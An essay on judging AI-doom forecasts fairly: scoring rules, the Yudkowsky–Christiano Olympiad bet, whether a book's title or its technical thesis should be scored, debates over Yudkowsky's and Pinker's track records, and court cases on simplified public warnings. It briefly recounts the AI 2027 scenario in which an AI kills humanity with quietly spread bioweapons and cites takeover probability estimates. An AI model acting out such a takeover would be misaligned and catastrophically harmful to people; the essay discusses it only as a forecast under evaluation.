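These revisions went in both directions, and the forecasters gave reasons each time, as people do when evidence can lower their confidence as well as raise it. For scoring, each forecast should keep its own date. If a superhuman coder appears in 2027, that will count in favour of the medians of April 2025 over those of January 2026, and the November forecast will deserve less credit because it came so late. What happens in 2027 will not settle every dispute. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If the AI Futures Project's figure were 60% and his were 45%, the arrival of such a researcher that year would favour the group's forecast by only 1.3 to 1.

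Kokotajlo has a longer record than this one scenario. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Alexander considers astonishingly accurate for its date. It did make mistakes. It predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come in 2024, but they came in 2022, and it expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says that reality followed the story more closely than he had expected. Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on world politics, had underestimated AI the most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. A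 judge therefore has good grounds for taking Kokotajlo's dates seriously.

None of those successes concerns extinction. Kaveh complains that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover everyone's death in two or three vague paragraphs. In *AI 2027*, the deaths come in 2030, when the AI uses a chemical spray to trigger biological weapons that have spread quietly. Kaveh doubts that anyone could carry out such a large operation unnoticed. A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress does little to answer that doubt, which is about logistics and motives.

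### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky has at least once put a number on a nearer event. In late 2021 he and Christiano were arguing about whether AI would improve in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky thought more likely, or along fairly smooth trends. They looked for a question they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano recorded both figures in a February 2022 LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

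In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Christiano's forecast of 8% gets a Brier score of 0.85, and Yudkowsky's, taken at 16%, gets 0.71, where lower is better. Both scores are poor because both men thought the event unlikely, but Yudkowsky's is clearly better. The likelihood ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, and that forecast scored very well because neither model solved it.

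Two to one is a small advantage, and Christiano had written beforehand that a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is equivalent to that ratio. Moving an undecided person to 98% would take a ratio of about 50 to 1, or five or six independent results like this one, all going the same way. Those results would also have to bear on the right question. An Olympiad medal is evidence about how fast AI improves, not about what an AI would want. Christiano, who lost that exchange, now puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

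## Which text should a fair judge score?

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a question and wrote down their numbers, so it was clear which text to score. In most disputes about AI risk, this is less clear. One author may have worded a claim differently in a title, a magazine article, a technical post and years of forum comments, and the judge's choice among them may determine the verdict.

### The case for the popular text

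The argument for scoring what the public reads has four premises:

1. A warning matters mainly because of its effect on decisions.
2. Voters and officials meet the popular text and rarely see the technical one.
3. The authors say they mean the popular text literally.
4. If a cautious paper could excuse a bold headline, authors would get the influence of the headline and the safety of the paper.

Events in 2026 support the second premise. The book had become a bestseller, as Singal notes, and Coxon's resignation post set off a political scramble, though others had made the same claims for years. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it dismaying how little anyone questioned those claims. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure of over 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only reply was "Wow.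 Oh my god." Hubinger's 2019 paper on how the danger might arise had not caused a similar reaction.

Some arithmetic supports the fourth premise. Suppose an author thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster that people would survive, so the forecast can be scored whether or not it happens. If the author says 10%, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If the author instead puts 98% in a headline and 10% in a paper, and afterwards gets the judge to score whichever looks better, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.0004 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.009. That is about a tenth of the honest score. A judge can prevent this by choosing the text before the outcome is known.

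One objection is that these premises are about influence, and an influential claim can be badly worded even when the theory behind it is right. "Smoking kills" is false of many smokers, but pointing this out doesn't help a judge decide whether smoking causes cancer. A defender of the popular text can fairly reply that the judge should then report only that the headline is false, without judging the theory. But the defender then concedes that scoring the headline doesn't answer the question most people care about.

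The third and fourth premises also fit Yudkowsky and Soares less well than their critics assume. The pair's website allows for a small chance of survival, so a literal reading of the title should too. *AGI Ruin* is as confident as anything Yudkowsky wrote for the public, so he can't defend his popular claims by pointing to a more cautious paper. If anything protects the title from criticism, it is the conditions in the thesis sentence, which is roughly what Shlegeris objected to. Coxon describes executives who sound sensible in the press and frightened in private. If that is right, they have the opposite gap, and a judge who scored only their public words would wrongly credit them with being calm.

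### The case for the technical text

A judge who wants to know whether superintelligence would kill everyone should score the best statement of the theory, because if a careful version survives the evidence, the failure of a careless one doesn't matter. Defenders add that short formats force omissions. A six-word title can't include the thesis sentence's two conditions, and it seems unfair to penalise authors for that.

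The point about length applies to conditions but much less to hedges. Hubinger fitted a probability and a deadline into one sentence on X, while Yudkowsky had a whole article in TIME and still dropped his "most likely" by the end. Specialist writing also leaves things out. One LessWrong commenter describes arguing for hope among people who are already worried about AI and for caution among people who merely find it exciting, each time omitting what that audience already accepts. Anyone who read only one set of those comments would misjudge the commenter's overall view.

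It is also unclear which technical text a judge should score, because no single text unites the field, as Barnett and colleagues remark. Carlsmith's report gives the most careful estimate, but its first estimate was 5%, and people might survive the catastrophe it describes. Finding its argument sound would not vindicate Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which says everyone will die. A defender of the book can answer that the judge should score the pair's own best statement of their theory, which is the thesis sentence and the long online supplement. That is the right choice for judging the theory, but few people who know the book's title will ever read the supplement.

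### Straw men and iron men

Philosophers who study bad arguments have names for what can go wrong with either choice. In a straw man, a critic distorts an opponent's argument and then refutes the distortion. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse pointed out in 2006 that a critic can do much the same damage by accurately quoting the opponent's weakest argument and treating it as the whole case, which is now called a weak man. In an example from Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), supporters of local food say that buying local saves fuel, needs less fertiliser and helps nearby farms. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement "loco". A hollow man is worse, because the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to unnamed people ("some say").

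A judge who refutes the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and concludes that there is nothing to worry about has attacked a weak man. So has a judge who finds the virus in the Sable story implausible and stops there. Aikin and Casey think it is sometimes acceptable to pick a weak target. For example, a music teacher may tell a student that the violin sounds like a tortured cat, and people may reasonably refute a bad argument that many others believe. Aikin and Casey object when the critic then closes the discussion too early or implies without good grounds that the opponent isn't worth listening to. By that standard, a judge may fairly score the title as long as they say that they have scored only the title.

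The opposite mistake is the iron man, in which someone replaces an argument with a better one that its author didn't make. In Aikin and Casey's example, the American television interviewer Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising them. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office than when he arrived. This is a much better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl look as though she had her facts wrong.

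There are good reasons to improve an opponent's argument, since people learn most from testing the best version. Aikin and Casey say it becomes a fallacy in any of four situations:

- The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Improving it takes time that more important matters need.
- It encourages the speaker to go on arguing badly.
- It makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

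The last of these applies most directly to the dispute over the book. When Raemon told critics of the title that many of them didn't really disagree with the thesis sentence, he made it seem that they had misread the book, even if what they had said about the title was correct. In the third situation, the worry is that authors have little reason to write accurate titles if sympathetic readers always repair them. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey 2016) turns this worry into an argument that open-mindedness has limits.

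Stevens (2021) explains in *Fooling the Victim* that a critic's reasoning in a straw man argument may contain no error, and that the problem shows only when someone compares the portrayal of the opponent's view with a more accurate one. Most of the public has never seen the more accurate version. Aikin and Casey (2017) add in *Straw man* that the misrepresentation can keep affecting the people it convinced long after the argument ends. So whichever text a judge scores, readers need to see the other one beside it.

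### Choosing the text by the question

Both arguments look stronger than they are because each starts from a different question. The defender of the technical text wants to know whether a theory is true. The defender of the popular text wants to know whether to trust someone, or whether it was right to publish something. These call for different evidence:

| Question | What to score |
|---|---|
| Is the theory true? | Its best statement, whoever wrote it |
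| Should people trust the speaker's judgement? | Everything the speaker has said with confidence, in any format |
| Was it responsible to publish this? | What the intended audience would take from it |

The most common mistake is to apply the verdict from one row to another. Yudkowsky being a poor forecaster would be no reason to doubt that AI systems acquire unintended goals. Even if the theory is true, it could have been irresponsible to publish it in a form that readers would misunderstand.

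A judge who scores a publication by its audience needs some idea of who that audience is. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Steven Balik, an activist investor, then accused Yudkowsky of "calling for bombing stuff" in a debate with the podcaster Shapira, *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*. Yudkowsky's TIME article does mention airstrikes, but as something governments would do to enforce a worldwide ban. A judge should ask what an ordinary reader would take from that, because hardly any serious warning would pass if the standard were the most hostile or unstable reader.

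A judge who keeps the questions apart can also score the gap between what an author believes and what the author's popular text conveys. Let p be the probability the author would give after careful thought, and q the probability that a typical reader takes from the popular text. The author's expected Brier score from saying q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the unavoidable penalty for not knowing the future. The second is the penalty for the gap between what an author believes and what the title conveys, and a judge can calculate it without waiting for an outcome. For an author who believes 93% and whose title conveys 95%, the second penalty is 0.0004. For one who believes 69% and publishes the same title, it is 0.068, about 170 times as much. This quantifies the earlier finding that the title is close to a simplification for some people and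 a different claim for others.

The formula also applies to people who play down a danger. An executive who believes the risk is 20% but conveys 2% has a gap of 0.032. That seems too lenient for someone who has hidden nine tenths of the risk, and a judge who cared about small probabilities might prefer to compare odds. Finding q is a larger problem, because nobody seems to have asked readers what probability they take from the book's title. Until someone does, a judge can say only whether the title conveys more or less risk than the writers believe, and whether the gap looks large.

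A LessWrong commenter thought the discussion of the book had gone badly because the book is both a set of arguments to consider on their merits and an attempt to influence policy. People who approached it one way talked past people who approached it the other way, and each side came to doubt the other's competence and good faith. We would expect this if some of them were asking whether the theory is true and others whether it was right to publish the book. Neel Nanda answered these questions separately in the same discussion. He disagrees with the title and the thesis and considers the authors overconfident, but he also thinks, without contradiction, that they acted reasonably given their beliefs and that the book is probably good for the world on balance.

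One objection to using several questions is that a judge can always find one that gives the desired verdict. Announcing the question first, as with the choice of text, prevents this. A better objection is that the questions aren't independent for ordinary people. People who can't assess the best statement of a theory have to rely on those who can, so their answer about whether it is true depends heavily on whom they trust. This is why past predictions carry so much weight in public arguments about AI.

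### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Shariatmadari's 2025 Guardian review of the MIRI book, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, says Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2010 as his guess for when advanced nanotechnology would *arrive*. He did think that someone would almost certainly misuse it, that it could destroy the planet, and that superintelligence had better come first. But the review turned a guess about a technology's arrival into a deadline for extinction, shortening the claim much as critics say the book's title does. An accurate account would still be unflattering, because the 2010 guess was wrong and so was another of his 1999 forecasts, "nanowar, before 2015", which Yudkowsky himself later quoted.

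The fullest case for counting such claims is *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Garfinkel accepts that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments and take the danger seriously. He objects to deference, the habit of adopting a probability because a respected person holds it. He argues that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other clever people who have thought about AI risk for a long time, because Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

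Garfinkel gives six examples. Two are forecasts that clearly failed, the one about nanotechnology and one from 2001 that Yudkowsky's own small team would build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Three are more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team building a world-changing AI in a basement with little computing power. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, and put too much weight on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. The sixth example is that Yudkowsky, in Garfinkel's view, had not acknowledged the other five.

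Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was barely twenty when he made the first prediction, and that digging it up was like criticising someone's school essays. Garfinkel rejected the comparison, arguing that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one. Both of Garfinkel's points have some merit, but people's judgement improves after twenty, and the judge has plenty of later evidence. The prediction should count against Yudkowsky, but less than if he had made the same mistake at forty.

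Another reply was that Yudkowsky has disowned these views. His website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One commenter answered that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. That is right if the question is how often Yudkowsky has been wrong, but whether to trust him now depends a good deal on whether he learned from his mistakes, since someone who can explain a mistake is less likely to repeat it. The two sides disagree about whether he did. Garfinkel found essays in which Yudkowsky explained why he had been slow to worry about AI, but none on why his forecasts had been overconfident. A defender pointed to a later imaginary dialogue in which another character mocks the young Yudkowsky for giving dates without a probability distribution. Yudkowsky, speaking as himself, grants that the young man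 was "plainly and simply wrong" but calls it unreasonable to hold him to modern standards.

The wording of the old predictions matters too. The 2001 forecast came with a warning, which Garfinkel leaves out, that it was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. If a judge of trustworthiness scores what people said with confidence, this example should count for less than it does in his post, and the claim that someone would almost certainly misuse nanotechnology should count for more than the predicted date.

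How the examples were selected is a more serious problem, and Garfinkel openly calls them cherry-picked. He thinks this is fair when many readers already have great respect for someone who often mentions his own successes. An invented example shows how much selection can weaken evidence. Suppose a careful forecaster is badly wrong in 5% of predictions and an overconfident one in 20%, and each has made 40. If a judge draws two predictions at random and both are badly wrong, the likelihood ratio is (0.20 ÷ 0.05)², or 16 to 1 in favour of overconfidence. If a critic instead searches all 40 and reports finding at least two bad ones, the ratio is only about 1.7 to 1, because the chance of finding that many is over 99% for the overconfident forecaster but also about 60% for the careful one.

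Garfinkel explains in his later reflections that he first meant to claim that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. That would have been stronger evidence, because nobody has 40 beliefs of that kind. He dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it, and he now thinks his post didn't do enough to support its conclusion about deference. He also said he might remove the example about coherence arguments. A fair list today would have to include the Olympiad forecast, on which Yudkowsky did better than Christiano.

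Richard Ngo, first author of the deep-learning paper, raised a different objection: people who open up a new subject will make more mistakes than those who wait, and "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Counting errors therefore rewards people who say little or repeat the consensus. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving unusually reliable probabilities. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would correct for that and keep listening to him. In his example, someone thinks a claim is 10% likely and Yudkowsky says 90%. That person halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight, which yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%, double the original estimate.

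Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the exact figure could matter far more than this. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent a pandemic from ending humanity keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, it keeps one ten-thousandth, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. Shah had only heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was so high. But funders who defer to someone on which ideas to take seriously need to be careful about also deferring on the number.

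None of this shows whether the current warning is true. Shariatmadari writes that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". He suggests that Yudkowsky's extreme estimate could reflect either obsession or unusually thorough thought. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. Garfinkel would prefer people to rely on an average of that sort, though he warns that those who choose to think about AI risk for years may have been more worried to begin with.

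### One rule for both sides

A scoring standard is worth little if people apply it only to their opponents. In the wider argument over Garfinkel's post, one participant accused one of Yudkowsky's critics of refusing to count his successes as a track record because they weren't numerical forecasts on a public platform, while welcoming Garfinkel's list of his failures, which weren't numerical either. A fair judge would count successes and failures of the same kind, quote each claim with its date and hedges, and give everyone similar credit for admitting mistakes.

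The exchange between Scott Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026 is a good test case because each man scored the other. Pinker had long been sceptical of AI doom. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling such discussions "unmoored from" biology, psychology, real AI and the history of technology, and complaining of long chains of reasoning that stack dubious assumptions. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker declined in an open letter, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing.

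Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten, first addressing whether Pinker's arguments were true and then whether Pinker had acted responsibly. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, and cited research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a given test. He also cited a 2017 joke paper, whose first author was the same Ben Garfinkel, that uses similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human, since some things are tall and others wide.

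This deals well with the claim that intelligence can't be compared, but less well with the point about observation, since even a very intelligent system might need slow experiments before it could, say, design a weapon. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker attributes to "doomer scenarios" a superintelligence with perfect omniscience, but Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence doesn't require omniscience. Unless Pinker can name someone who assumes it, he is arguing against a position no one holds. The force of his earlier complaint about chains of assumptions also depends on which text he means. It has some force against the TIME article, but Carlsmith gave every step in his argument a probability and ended up at 5%.

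Alexander then scores Pinker on his public statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable". The 2022 case is the clearest. Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Aaronson's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, written at the time, also places Pinker among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander among those more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem easily. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The length of task that AI can complete has since grown exponentially, doubling at short intervals, so he was wrong by at least that measure.

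Pinker had already conceded part of this. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his September letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. Pinker should get some credit for this if Yudkowsky gets some for disowning his early forecasts. The warning about selection applies to Alexander's list as much as to Garfinkel's, because Alexander chose the statements.

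In November Pinker applied the same scrutiny to Alexander. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by quoting the extinction passage of *AI 2027*. Alexander helped write that scenario, so it is fair to count it when deciding how far to trust him. Pinker then says that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three without giving dates, and adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away.

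Pinker reports that their medians were "somewhat longer", which many newspapers left out. But 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AI to reach superhuman ability, and in the passage he quotes, the killing starts in mid-2030. A reader who took his next paragraph at face value would think Alexander expected extinction within about a year. The Guardian's review made the same mistake about nanotechnology, treating the date a technology arrives as the date of the disaster. The one in five and the one in three also come from separate essays, and the one in five is more recent.

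| Claim | How confident | Result by December 2026 | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | "My own guess" | Wrong | Disowned everything from 2001 or earlier |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI surpasses people by 2020 | "Only a guess" | Wrong | The same |
| Pinker, 2022: larger models will still fail simple sums | A guess | Wrong | Admitted underestimating language models |
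| Pinker, 2023: AI will not improve exponentially | "I doubt" | Wrong for length of task | The same |
| Alexander, 2022: larger models will get past such failures | A prediction without a number | Right | None needed |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: superhuman AI most likely in 2027 | Most likely year, with later medians | Open | Co-authors moved their dates later, then earlier |
| Alexander, 2026: 20% chance that AI causes extinction | A probability | Open | None |

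Based on the record in this table, Alexander is the better guide to how fast AI improves. That is a reason to trust him on that subject, where he has been tested, but it is little evidence about his 20%, which depends on what a superintelligence would want and whether anyone could stop it.

Both men have also endorsed standards that apply to themselves. In a 2018 book Pinker criticised writers on technological risk for ignoring the psychological effect of a "drumbeat of doom". He cited a survey in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore look after themselves and their families. One critic replied in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* that some of these writers had thought hard about such effects and tried to give readers hope. But if Pinker judges alarming books by what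 they do to readers, he should judge his own reassurances the same way, and someone who believed him in 2022 would have been badly prepared for the AI systems of 2026.

Alexander once defended Pinker against this sort of attack. In his 2019 essay *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, he mocked people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over his remarks on AI. He described Pinker as a "black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and said readers should keep the good ones and discard the rest. Seven years later he called Pinker's writing dishonorable. The two positions are consistent if the essay is about where to look for true ideas and the letter is about what a famous intellectual owes the public. The same distinction then has to apply to Yudkowsky. Readers can value him as a source of ideas however his forecasts about nanotechnology turned out, and still hold him to account for what he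 tells the readers of TIME.

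## How have courts and regulators treated experts whose public and technical statements differed?

No court appears to have ruled on a warning that AI will kill everyone. But courts and regulators in Italy, England and the United States have taken different approaches to public messages about earthquakes, climate change and health that simplified the evidence or overstated its certainty.

### The L'Aquila trials

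In early 2009, mostly small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* reports that residents were confused and increasingly alarmed, partly because a local amateur said he had evidence of a coming earthquake. On 31 March a group of scientists and officials met in the city to assess the danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

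Prosecutors brought manslaughter charges over 29 of the deaths against seven men who had attended the meeting. They argued that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people who would otherwise have gone outside when the tremors started that night. They did not argue that the seven should have predicted the earthquake, which nobody can do.

The meeting and the public message differed. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, who then ran Italy's geophysics institute, said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but that nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the government's Civil Protection Department, told the public in a television interview that there was no danger, and that scientists kept telling him the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. He recorded the interview a few hours before the scientists met.

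In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years, two more than the prosecutors had requested. He treated the meeting and the publicity as one act, finding that the interviews matched the minutes and attributing De Bernardinis's interview to the whole group. In his 943 pages of reasons, which Physics World quotes, he accused the defendants of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department. There was some support for this accusation, as Rosen (2014) reports a wiretap on which Bertolaso called the meeting a "media move" to calm the public.

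Two years later, three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, judging the meeting separately from the publicity. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reports that they found the six blameless and called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious". They held that the meeting met none of the legal criteria for a session of the Major Risks Commission, the government's advisory panel. That undermined the idea that everyone present shared the duties of an official body. De Bernardinis also gave the interview before the meeting started, so he could hardly have been reporting its discussion, which counts against Billi's view.

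A manslaughter conviction also required proof that words had caused deaths, so both courts had to decide whether people had stayed indoors because of what they heard. Crispi writes in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018) that at trial Billi relied on a social science theory about how shared beliefs guide behaviour, while the appeal judges relied on generalisations from ordinary experience. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the appeal court cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13.

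In November 2015, Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld both the acquittals and the conviction (Cartlidge 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). Its judgment states the principle that scientific inquiry is free and that a scientist's responsibility to society begins when the work becomes public (quoted in Cavallo 2016, *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*).

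By that principle, the acquittal of Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, looks less obvious than the others. He also took part in a press conference afterwards, which the prosecution said had conveyed a reassuring message too. AGI (2016) reports that a judge also acquitted Bertolaso, even though he had inspired the meeting. The courts punished only the man who had said on television that there was no danger.

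In 2024 a civil court refused damages to the families of students killed in the L'Aquila earthquake. According to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024), the judges found no proof that the experts, other than De Bernardinis, had set out to calm people or play down the data. They also decided that the students had stayed indoors by their own incautious choice, not because anyone had reassured them.

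### Al Gore's film in English schools

In 2007 the British government sent every state secondary school in England a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary in which former US vice-president Al Gore warns about climate change. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, sued the education secretary rather than Gore, asking the High Court to declare this unlawful. The Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote "partisan political views" and requires them to present political issues to pupils in a balanced way.

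In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, Burton (2007) judged Gore's film against the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Dimmock's barrister accepted, for the purposes of the hearing, as representing the scientific consensus. The barrister also produced a long list of alleged errors, of which Burton considered nine. Burton put the word "errors" in quotation marks and explained that he was asking whether Gore had departed from the mainstream view in ways that served his political argument, not deciding scientific questions.

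Three of the nine show how different the departures were:

- **Sea level.** Gore describes what would happen to Florida, Shanghai and Manhattan if Greenland's ice melted, or half of it and half of West Antarctica's. The judge called this "distinctly alarmist", because a rise of seven metres would take millennia.
- **Pacific islands.** Gore says that the citizens of some Pacific nations "have all had to evacuate to New Zealand". The judge found no evidence that any such evacuation had happened.
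- **Polar bears.** Gore cites a study of bears that drowned while swimming up to 60 miles to find ice. The only study that either side could find reported four bears that had drowned because of a storm.

The evacuation claim was unsupported, and a caveat would not have fixed it. The sea-level passage is more like the disputed short claims about AI. Gore says "if" and gives no date, so his words are compatible with the IPCC's timescale, but the judge objected to the impression that the flooding might come soon.

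Climate scientists mostly defended the film. Peter Stott, the government's expert witness, told the court that Gore's account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate", and Burton had no doubt that Stott was right. After the judgment, the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Michael Mann wrote on the blog RealClimate that nobody should expect a film to have the depth of a scientific paper. They thought the judge had attributed claims to Gore that he had not made, and noted that the sea-level passage gives no timescale. But they supported giving teachers guidance on the disputed points. Their defence of the passage works for what Gore literally said, but it doesn't address the judge's worry about what a fourteen-year-old would take from it.

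Dimmock's barrister wanted opposing views to get equal time. The judge refused, holding that "balanced" means only fair and dispassionate, and that a teacher may give very little attention to the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He also held that whether presenting a one-sided film promotes its views depends on the guidance that comes with it. The government had put its original guidance on a website and had not dealt adequately with any of the nine points. The judge concluded that the government would have broken the law if the case had not led it to change the guidance.

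The government rewrote the guidance and agreed to send schools printed copies. On sea level, the new guidance warned teachers that pupils might expect a seven-metre rise within decades, and added the missing timescale, which the IPCC put at millennia. It also said that even small rises would be very serious, with many millions more people flooded each year by the 2080s. The judge made no order except about costs, and schools could show the film uncut.

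The legal blog Head of Legal called the judgment an unfortunate exercise in micromanaging teaching. The criticism has some merit, since few documentaries would match a report by hundreds of experts line by line. But the remedy was mild, and it applied only to a government that was sending the film to children.

### The overall impression of an advertisement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

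The FTC judges what an advertisement claims by the overall impression it leaves. True statements in the text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. Misleading a significant minority of readers is enough. However, advertisers don't have to guard against foolish readings. The FTC gives the example of a few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

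The rule against relying on the small print has exceptions. In one case, the FTC accepted that the text of a competition advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. In another, it allowed the maker of Litton microwave ovens to put a minor qualification in fine print, but not the fact that its survey had covered only repair agencies Litton had authorised. The exceptions depend on whether the audience will read the qualification and how much difference it makes.

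The FTC applied the rule to POM Wonderful, a company that sold pomegranate juice as good for the heart. *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015) describes the research the company had sponsored. In one study, ten of 19 patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year, and a measure of plaque in their arteries fell by up to 30%. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo. In 2008 and 2009, years after both larger studies had ended, the company ran seventy advertisements that publicised the small study, including the 30% figure, and mentioned neither of the larger ones.

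Some of the company's advertisements contained hedges. One from 2010 called its studies "promising", "initial" and "preliminary". The FTC decided that one or two adjectives did not change the overall impression when the company described the results in glowing terms, and that "promising" made the claim sound better. An effective disclaimer would have stated that the evidence was inconclusive. A federal appeals court upheld this finding in 2015.

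The company paid no fine. The FTC ordered it to stop making misleading claims and required at least two randomised trials to support any future claim that its products treat or prevent disease. Srinivasan reduced the requirement to one trial. The FTC did not have to prove that the people responsible knew the advertisements were misleading, because it sought only to change what they said in future.

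Intuit, a software company, advertised its TurboTax program as "free", usually with a note that the offer covered only "simple tax returns", which most Americans do not have. The FTC found the advertisements deceptive, but a federal appeals court threw out its order in March 2026. The court held in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026) that claims of deceptive advertising must go before a federal court, not the FTC's own judge. It did not decide whether the advertisements were misleading, so it left the overall-impression rule unchanged.

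### The three cases compared

| Case | Who was judged | Against what standard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila | Six scientists and the official who spoke on television | Whether each man's own conduct was at fault and caused deaths | Acquittals; a two-year sentence for the official |
| Dimmock | The government department that sent out the film | Education law, with the IPCC report as the scientific yardstick | Corrected guidance alongside the uncut film |
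| POM Wonderful | The company and its managers | The impression on a reasonable consumer, and the evidence that specialists would require | An order restricting future claims |

The cases differ most in how far a careful technical statement protected anyone. It protected the L'Aquila scientists, because someone else had made the careless public statement, but not POM Wonderful, which had both sponsored the research and written the advertisements. In Dimmock, the technical account made the popular one acceptable to the court, but only after the government had packaged the two together.

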